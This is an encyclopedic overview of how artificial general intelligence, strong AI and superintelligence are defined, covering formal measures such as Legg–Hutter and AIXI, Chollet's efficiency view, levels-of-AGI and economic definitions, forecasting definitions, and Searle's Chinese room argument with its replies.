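# Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence: definitions, the strong-AI debate and forecasts of when they will arrive

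## What "general intelligence", "strong AI" and "superintelligence" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of human cognitive work at about human level or better. Superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers have pursued general machine intelligence, under various names, since the field of artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s. For about as long, philosophers have disputed whether such a machine would understand anything, and forecasters have predicted when it will arrive. Some writers use "AGI", "strong AI" and "superintelligence" as synonyms, while others use them for three different things, and many disagreements depend on which of the three a speaker means.

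### Narrow and general systems

In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. But it could not play draughts, explain a move to a beginner or read a newspaper report of the match, and its engineers would have had to write a new program for each of these tasks. Kasparov could do all of them, and could learn an unfamiliar game from a page of rules. Deep Blue was narrow AI, a system that is capable in one task or a few and cannot carry that ability over to others. It already played chess better than nearly every human, but it lacked the breadth of AGI.

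Human intelligence is not completely general either. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that gave the field its name, Pennachin and Goertzel observe that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is set in a familiar social situation. In situations that evolution did not equip us for, we fall back on slow methods such as mathematics. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and no serious proposal for AGI requires a machine that can solve every problem.

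### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper warning that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each set off an arms race between rival states. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that then required a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems did not have to resemble the brain or be "conscious".

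Gubrud's definition did not require consciousness because consciousness did not matter to his argument. He held that people had limited the pace of weapons production during the Cold War, because they tire, make mistakes and resist being marched into senseless wars. Machines that replaced them would remove that limit whether or not they had an inner life. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". The omission makes the definition look more like a neutral account of intelligence than it was.

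The term entered general use by another route. In the early 2000s, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew the title would cause trouble and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper at the time, and Goertzel learned of it some years later.

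The editors meant something different from what Gubrud had meant. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, describe AI systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems in varied settings and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built. The opening chapter goes further and speaks of a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". Gubrud's tireless factory manager might well fail this description. On the other hand, the editors set no human standard of performance. They rejected the phrase "human-level intelligence", on the ground that people's competence varies so much from task to task that the phrase hardly applies to a machine of non-human design. A system could thus have met their definition while doing most jobs worse than a person, and so have failed Gubrud's. (Legg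 later worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a formal measure of intelligence that makes no reference to people at all.)

Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a new term because the meaning of "AI" had narrowed. The computer scientist Pei Wang writes in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction he still updates, that most AI researchers turned from general-purpose systems to specialised ones in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. Many in the group that formed around Goertzel and Pennachin's book saw AGI as AI in its original sense. About 40 of them met at a workshop in 2006, and they started a conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

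Not everyone welcomed the label. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, calls it a pejorative. In her view, it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on games, although work on games later helped to advance machine intelligence. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how the meaning then changed. Machines kept struggling to handle physical objects, and common definitions of AGI dropped physical work, until the term came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Present definitions refer to "cognitive" work because of this change, although Gubrud's examples had included a mine and an aircraft.

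### Superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it outperforms humans only at chess. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a detailed simulation of a human brain running ten thousand times as fast as the biological original, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
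- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many lesser intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far outstrips that of any existing mind or organisation. Firms and scientific communities are weak versions. A strong version might be ten million copies of one capable researcher, dividing a problem among themselves and sharing each result at once.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The comparison here is with other animals. A larger troop of chimpanzees, or a troop given more time, would still not arrive at calculus, and a quality superintelligence might stand to us as we stand to them.

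The first two forms need no intellect deeper than our own, so AGI and superintelligence are closer than the two terms suggest. Gubrud argued in 1997 that a machine with human reasoning would also have direct access to fast calculation and stored facts, that its makers could copy it instead of schooling each new one for twenty years, and that its components would signal about a million times faster than neurons. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence", he wrote, "is thus probably to surpass human capability." The mathematician I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that such a machine could design better machines than itself.

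Legg prefers a scale, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and superintelligence lies beyond that. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University website, makes no such distinctions and uses "superintelligence", "artificial general intelligence" and "strong AI" as names for an intellect that greatly exceeds ours.

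### Language models and agents

Most current claims about AGI concern language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. During training, the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next in a passage, and a training program adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. To write, the model picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, reason at length before answering and use tools. An AI agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. Given a goal, the model proposes an action, such as running code or opening a web page. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is done.

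The software around a model makes it harder to say how capable the model itself is. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and nobody uses the bare model. They acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its tools, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. AGI refers to a level and breadth of ability, and language models are one way of trying to reach it, though Wang finds that many people now use the two terms as synonyms.

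### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If these came from ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the question, which Turing thought absurd. He replaced the original question with a closely related one in less ambiguous words, based on a party game.

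The game involves a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room, exchanges typed messages with the other two and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then supposed that a machine takes the man's place, and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. To succeed, the machine has to deceive about as well as a man does. Later in the paper Turing had a man play the woman's part, and most readers since have ignored the players' sexes altogether. Copeland, introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), lists a computer, a human interrogator and a human "foil". In this simpler form, known as the Turing test, a judge converses by text and must tell the machine from the person.

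Turing saw two merits in the design. Typed messages separate intellectual from physical capacities, so a machine is not penalized for its appearance, and the questions can cover almost any subject. In his sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet, is asked to add 34957 and 70764, and then is given a chess problem. The witness takes about thirty seconds to answer the sum with 105621, but the correct total is 105721. If the mistake is deliberate, it illustrates that the game rewards seeming human, because a machine that added instantly and without error would give itself away.

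Turing himself raised the objection that the imitation game is unfair to machines, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called the objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. Pennachin and Goertzel conclude that passing the test is sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary. They add that people would fail the reverse test, because a person cannot imitate a pocket calculator without long delays.

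Turing was also asking whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well", regardless of what the machines of 1950 could do. He showed that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves in steps between definite states, so there is no need to search among different kinds of hardware. The question is then whether a suitable program exists, and Turing's critics later focused on that.

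### Two senses of "strong AI"

Thirty years later the American philosopher John Searle took up the question that Turing had put aside. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he distinguished two views of what computers contribute to the study of the mind. Weak AI is the view that computers are tools that help psychologists state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" that literally understands, and that its program explains how people understand.

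Searle directly criticized claims about a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale University that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man receives a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could infer that he did not, although the story does not include this fact. Supporters of weak AI can value the program as a simulation of human inference, while supporters of strong AI also believe that it understood the story. Searle did not object to weak AI, and he accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines. But he used the thought experiment known as the Chinese room to argue that running a program could never be enough for thinking.

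Outside philosophy, "strong AI" acquired a second meaning. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what others call AGI, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel says he wanted a new term partly because Searle had already defined "strong AI" differently, and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of a program as strong at chess as Deep Blue. Even so, the preface to his book with Pennachin refers to scientists who believe in "the fundamental possibility of strong AI", where the term plainly means AGI.

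Because "strong AI" has two meanings, Searle's argument is easily misunderstood. In his thought experiment, Searle assumes that the answers coming out of the room are indistinguishable from those of a native Chinese speaker, but denies that producing them amounts to understanding Chinese. Someone who hears that he refuted "strong AI", and takes the phrase in Kurzweil's sense, will conclude that computers cannot reach human-level ability, which Searle's paper does not argue. It is also a mistake to think that human-level performance would prove Searle wrong. A system that did every office job as well as a company's staff would be strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, but it would not refute Searle's argument. From here on, "strong AI" has only Searle's meaning, and "AGI" refers to human-level ability.

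### Ability, understanding and date

Three questions are separate: what a machine can do, whether it understands or has a mind, and when a given level of ability will arrive. A machine's abilities do not settle whether it has a mind, because the two sides in the strong-AI debate can agree about every answer it gives and still disagree about whether it understands them. Having a mind does not guarantee ability either, since a dog has experiences but cannot keep accounts. Even understanding and consciousness may be separable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that one could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog and understand no language.

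Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on which abilities count as AGI, not on any claim about minds. Legg expects minimal AGI some years before full AGI, so two forecasters who agree on every technical point can name different years if they define AGI differently. Turing forecast how well computers would play the imitation game in about fifty years' time, and in the same paragraph called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Scientists who thought AGI was possible still disagreed about when it would arrive, and Goertzel and Pennachin had heard serious estimates from them ranging from five or ten years to centuries.

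## Defining and formalising general intelligence

To judge whether a machine is an AGI, researchers must decide which tasks count, how much weight each gets, how well the machine must do them, and how much time, data or money it may use. Some researchers define general intelligence mathematically, and others by how efficiently a system learns, how its performance compares with people's, or what paid work it can do. A few doubt that the term refers to anything definite.

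### The Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Most described an individual who succeeds at something in surroundings they do not fully know in advance. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

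To make the sentence mathematical, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Because the environment determines what earns a reward, almost any game, puzzle or job fits the scheme. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an agent that notices this and changes its guess will earn more.

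The measure adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- **μ** is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the light of what has happened so far.
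- **E** is the set of all environments whose rules a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Without that ceiling, an endless series of rewards could add up to infinity.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment.
- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity because no much shorter program does.
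- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because equal weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to a finite total. They gave simpler environments more weight because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

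The measure ranks some familiar cases as expected. Deep Blue does well only at chess, which carries little weight because it is complex, so its score is very low. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

However, a broad agent does not always outscore a narrow one. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two scores 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.5 in each scores 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.4375. Deep Blue's low score therefore depends on the complexity of chess as well as on the program's narrowness. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same objection on a larger scale, pointing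 out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the simpler ones determine almost all of an agent's score.

Another difficulty is that a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to a "reference machine", a universal computer that can imitate any other. If a different reference machine reverses the three complexities, the weights become 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The generalist still scores 0.4375, but the specialist falls to 0.125 and the ranking flips, although neither agent has changed. A well-known theorem limits how much complexities can differ between machines, because one machine can simulate another with a program of fixed length. In this example no complexity changed by more than two bits, but a two-bit change alters a weight by a factor of four, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

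### AIXI and what cannot be computed

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment and weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it accounts for the history so far. It then works through all possible future exchanges and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It starts with no specific knowledge of its environment and learns from experience.

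Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact Υ, because both depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Proving that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string requires knowing whether any shorter program ever prints it. Some of those programs run for ever, and no general procedure can identify them all. Even if the complexities were known, the search through all possible futures would be far too large.

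Limit computability is a weaker standard than computability. A quantity is "limit computable" if some program produces a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI fails this standard too. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, which is very hard to establish. An agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best action avoids this difficulty, and Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable agent of this kind.

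Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also serve as a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although no finite set of checks can confirm this. If they defined randomness by a particular set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This comparison is a good answer to the complaint about computability, but it does not resolve the complaint about reference machines, which is that several exact answers exist and conflict with one another.

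In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude that the measure is relative to the choice of reference machine. They took the first action that a given AIXI would choose and constructed an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever, while any other action leads to full reward forever. A suitable reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, so AIXI scores close to 0 and agents that choose a different first action score close to 1. With a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reaches a similar result, that whoever picks the machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on one chosen environment.

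These machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had expected natural ones to produce similar ratings of highly capable agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tested this using random programs from a simple reference machine as environments. The results were sensible and held up under minor changes to the machine, but Legg and Veness tested no other machines. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". A definition could admit only machines that a short program can translate into a standard one, but Leike and Hutter observe that someone must then choose the standard.

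The measure also sets no threshold for AGI. It only ranks agents, and Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score. They thought some learning algorithms might score not far below humans, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Leike and Hutter also note that an agent could score well on the measure by memorising what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period. It would look up each action in an enormous table and learn nothing. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of consequence because they care only about how an agent performs, not how it works inside.

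The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is only the output of intelligence, and that developers can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge it started with), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has already met.

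Suppose three programs play a new board game equally well. One uses an expert strategy written by its programmers, another played ten million practice games, and the third read the rules and played fifty games. All three would score the same on a test of skill. By Chollet's definition, the third is by far the most intelligent, provided it did not start with much relevant knowledge. Deep Blue and the giant look-up table rank near the bottom because their makers supplied the skill.

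*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) reduces Chollet's definition of intelligence to a ratio: the speed of acquiring skills divided by the amount of experience, knowledge and built-in structure. Chollet's exact version measures these quantities with algorithmic information theory, which includes Kolmogorov complexity, so it is no easier to compute than Υ. But he holds that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, so he does not try to cover all possible environments. He also holds that researchers should compare general AI with humans and give it a similar stock of starting knowledge.

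Legg and Hutter had considered making efficiency part of the definition but decided against it. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their example concerns computing resources, while Chollet's main concern is data. The two sides differ less on data than they seem to, because an agent that learns slowly loses reward while learning and so has a lower Υ. They disagree chiefly about built-in knowledge, which Legg and Hutter's measure does not penalise.

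A different objection is that efficient learning is only part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. For example, an experienced surgeon who now learns slowly can still diagnose a patient.

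This disagreement has practical consequences for language models. A model trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime may write excellent contracts and still be a very inefficient learner. Measuring learning efficiency discounts both inherited knowledge and experience, so the model is no more efficient if its training is treated as a kind of inheritance, comparable to human evolution. This inefficiency may not matter to an employer who wants a contract, but anyone who wants to know how the model will deal with a problem unlike any in its training has good reason to care about it. Chollet designed a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI, to test how well systems handle such unfamiliar problems.

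### Levels of performance and breadth

In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2024), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues return to judging systems by what they can do, regardless of how they acquired the ability. They grade systems by performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard). They modelled this on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, which runs from no automation to full automation.

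*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the scale for AI, which has six levels. Level 0 is software without AI. A level 1 or "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent" systems, at level 2, match the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" systems the 90th and "Virtuoso" systems the 99th. A level 5 or "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general form. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was Virtuoso Narrow AI, while Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of the time as Emerging AGI.

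The phrase "skilled adults" makes the scale demanding. A system that translates Finnish is compared with people who can translate Finnish, not with the average adult, who would score nothing. Even a Competent AGI, at level 2, has to match the median skilled adult on most tasks, which no human being does, so its abilities would be much broader than any individual person's.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the scale for offering only "narrow" and "general" when generality comes in degrees. A system at the 99th percentile on a third of all cognitive tasks fits neither label, because it is hardly narrow but does not reach that level on most tasks. They propose six grades of generality. An agent at G.0 has no ability in any domain. At G.1 it has mastered a single task, at G.2 a group of closely related tasks, and at G.3 several different kinds of task. G.4 covers most human cognitive domains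 and G.5 covers all of them. They put AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2 and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change, adding a "Broad" column between "narrow" and "general".

The criticism applies more to the table of levels than to the idea behind it, since Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower. Even with finer grades, somebody still has to decide what counts as one domain. If driving and translation are separate domains, it is unclear whether translating poetry is a third.

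### Economic definitions

Economic definitions use the labour market to choose the tasks an AGI must perform. OpenAI's charter uses the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work of economic value. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition, but require only that a system work "at or above human level". They don't require autonomy, because they want to measure task performance rather than the independent pursuit of goals. A system that drafts flawless reports but waits for a person to assign each one could therefore meet RAND's definition but not OpenAI's.

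Neither wording defines "most" or excludes physical work. If building, nursing and cooking count, a system without a body has to do nearly all the remaining work to reach a majority. When a machine makes some kind of work very cheap, that work may also shrink as a share of the economy, so the machine's success could leave it further from the threshold. Much demanding mental activity, such as bringing up a child, does not count because it earns no wage.

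The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses a much more precise wording. According to Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, by the standard of 2025.
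- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

If an accountant's job consists of twenty such tasks, the system must outperform an accountant in the top tenth of the profession on at least eighteen of them. It must also meet the same standard in law, programming and every other office occupation, and failing in even one disqualifies it. If the human work costs $60 an hour, the system may cost up to $300. The standard is fixed at 2025 so that it doesn't rise as professionals start to use AI themselves.

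This precise definition has some odd results. A system that costs six times as much as a person is not AGI, but would become AGI if computing got cheap enough, without any change in what it can do. A laboratory's system could meet every performance and cost requirement and still not count until it went on sale. The wording also leaves room for judgement about what a task is, and the forecast counts AGI as existing when more than half the panel agree that it does. A footnote in the same article describes the AGI question more loosely, as the year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That description sets a higher performance standard than the 90th percentile and no cost limit.

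Better definitions would not end the disagreement over when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who use the same definition and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Whether "human-level" means anything

Definitions of AGI differ widely in how much ability they require. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists sample definitions, including one by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Another definition requires outperforming the smartest people at every human cognitive skill, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

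Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that such variety is unavoidable because AGI has no absolute definition. He begins with the phrase "human-level intelligence", arguing that people differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, and that there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining the results. Like Pennachin and Goertzel, he adds that humans are not fully general. He concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot define a property of a machine.

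He then rejects the idea of a machine that can solve any problem, because some precisely stated problems are provably beyond any algorithm. If those are left out, the meaning of "universal" depends entirely on which problems are kept, and the word means only "good at the tasks on this list". He instead defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each task, a measure of success and a resource budget. Without these, he writes, claims about AGI are "not false but undefined". Leike and Hutter's results are a special case of this difficulty, since changing the reference machine changes how much each task counts.

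Majumdar also proves that a system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and cease to be AGI after an arbitrarily small change in the mix. How much this matters depends on how the change is measured. One method in the paper takes the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes assign to any set of tasks. If the threshold for AGI is success on 90% of tasks and a system succeeds on 95%, a shift of one percentage point leaves it with at least 94%, so a small shift can disqualify only a system close to the threshold. Another method measures how far the tasks themselves move. By that measure, slightly rewording every question is a small change, but a system that depends on the original wording could fail all of them.

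His last result is that no program can read the code of any given agent and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. The same is true of almost every interesting fact about what programs do, including whether a program ever makes an illegal move at chess. This matters to anyone hoping that a system could prove its own generality while rewriting itself, because no method of proof is guaranteed to work. Tests can still provide good evidence, as they do for the software engineers already rely on.

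One reply to the rest of Majumdar's argument is that a vague concept can still be useful. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, but many cases are clear. Similarly, Deep Blue is not an AGI on any reasonable choice of tasks and weights. If a system did all human cognitive work well on every reasonable choice, people could call it AGI without specifying one. Majumdar is right about the cases in between, where reasonable choices give different answers. In those cases, a claim that AGI has or has not arrived conveys very little unless it specifies the tasks and weights. His demand can be met, and LEAP comes close by stating a range of tasks, a standard of success and a limit on cost.

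Researchers can also define "human-level" more precisely by measuring people. Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

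This gives "human-level" a reference group but leaves a choice of standard, because a system above the median in all ten faculties is not equivalent to a median person. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. The true share is higher, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but it is still far below half.

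### One system under each definition

Imagine a system that any company can buy. It works through a computer without supervision and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on 95% of the non-physical tasks in every office occupation. It cannot do physical work, and it costs eight times as much as a human employee. It needs a thousand times as much practice as a person does to learn a skill that its training did not cover.

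| Definition | Is the system an AGI? |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward over all computable environments | No answer. Nobody can calculate the score, which depends on the reference machine, and there is no threshold. Slow learning would lower it. |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skill | No. It learns far less efficiently than a person, however good its work is. |
| Morris and colleagues: performance and generality | Probably "Expert AGI", level 3. Its slow learning counts against it, because general systems must be able to learn new skills. |
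| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: six grades of generality | The grades have no cut-off for AGI. It is probably at G.4, the majority of cognitive domains, and short of G.5. |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Yes if non-physical work makes up most of the value in the economy, otherwise no. |
| LEAP: professional performance at limited cost | No, because it costs more than five times as much as human labour. A price cut of 37.5% would make it an AGI. |
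| Burnell and colleagues: ten faculties compared with a human sample | Probably not at human level throughout, since it is likely to fall below the median in learning. |
| Majumdar: AGI only relative to stated conditions | No answer until someone specifies the tasks, their probabilities, the measure of success and the budget. |

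## Searle's Chinese room and the replies to it

A machine could satisfy every definition of AGI and still leave open whether it understands anything. Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding, however well the program performs. His paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 27 commentaries, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about whether the argument is sound.

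### The thought experiment

Searle was responding to the claim that a program from Schank's group at Yale understood the stories it answered questions about. The program used a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants, to infer details missing from a story. Searle proposed to test theories of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as they described.

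Searle imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and is not sure he could tell it from Japanese. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. A third batch arrives with further rules for which Chinese symbols to send back in response to which shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he sends back answers, and the English rules the program.

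The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. With practice, his Chinese answers become as good as his English ones, and nobody outside can tell that he speaks no Chinese. But he understands the English stories and has no idea that the Chinese ones mention a hamburger. When he answers in Chinese, he is doing exactly what a computer does when it runs the program. He concludes that if running the program does not make him understand Chinese, it does not make a computer understand Chinese either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks.

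Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. His understanding of Chinese was zero, however, and one clear case was all he needed. (Schank later took a similar view of computers. By 2015 he held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".)

Some critics object to the setting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds a strong Western bias in treating a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as unintelligible. This does not affect the logic, since the argument would work equally well with a Chinese speaker and a book of English symbols. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* makes the more substantial point that Searle gives the man advantages a computer lacks, because he understands his instructions and knows that Chinese is a language whose symbols refer to things. If even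 he cannot work out what the symbols mean, a computer seems less likely to. However, nothing inside a computer reads rules and puzzles over symbols, so his failure to understand may tell us very little about computers.

### The argument in premises

In 1984 Searle restated the argument in a form that does not mention the room:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have mental contents.
3. Form by itself is neither the same thing as content nor enough to produce it.
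4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself enough for a mind.

"Formal" means that the rules depend only on the shapes of symbols, not on what they stand for. A program that sorts words alphabetically works equally well on English and on gibberish. "Content" means intentionality, or being about something. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a person can hold it in any language. Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. The Chinese room is supposed to support it by describing a case with all the right form and no content.

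Several critics reply that a running program is more than form, because the computer running it is a physical system whose states cause one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers that makes this point: recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The conclusion is absurd because following a recipe involves physical things such as flour and heat.

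Searle's 1980 paper already argues that the physical details of a particular computer cannot help strong AI, because the same program could run on water pipes or wind machines. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that silicon matters. But all these machines share a pattern of causes and effects as well as a form, and functionalists hold that such a pattern is what makes a mind. They define a mental state by the job it does in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. Pain, on this view, is the state that injury usually causes and that makes a creature try to escape. A functionalist therefore has no reason to accept the third premise as Searle uses it, and the numbered argument can persuade a functionalist only if the thought experiment does.

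In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that computation exists only relative to an observer's interpretation. He thought that someone with enough ingenuity could interpret the moving molecules in a wall as running WordStar, an early word processor. The philosophers Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland replied that a real computer must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it did not receive. If the typist had pressed a different key, WordStar would have shown a different letter, but the wall would not have changed to match, so the interpretation fails.

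### The systems reply and the virtual mind

According to the systems reply, Searle is wrong to look for understanding in the man alone, because the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer. On this view, the whole system, which also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, understands Chinese.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle argued that the system does not understand Chinese either, because it contains nothing that is not in the man.

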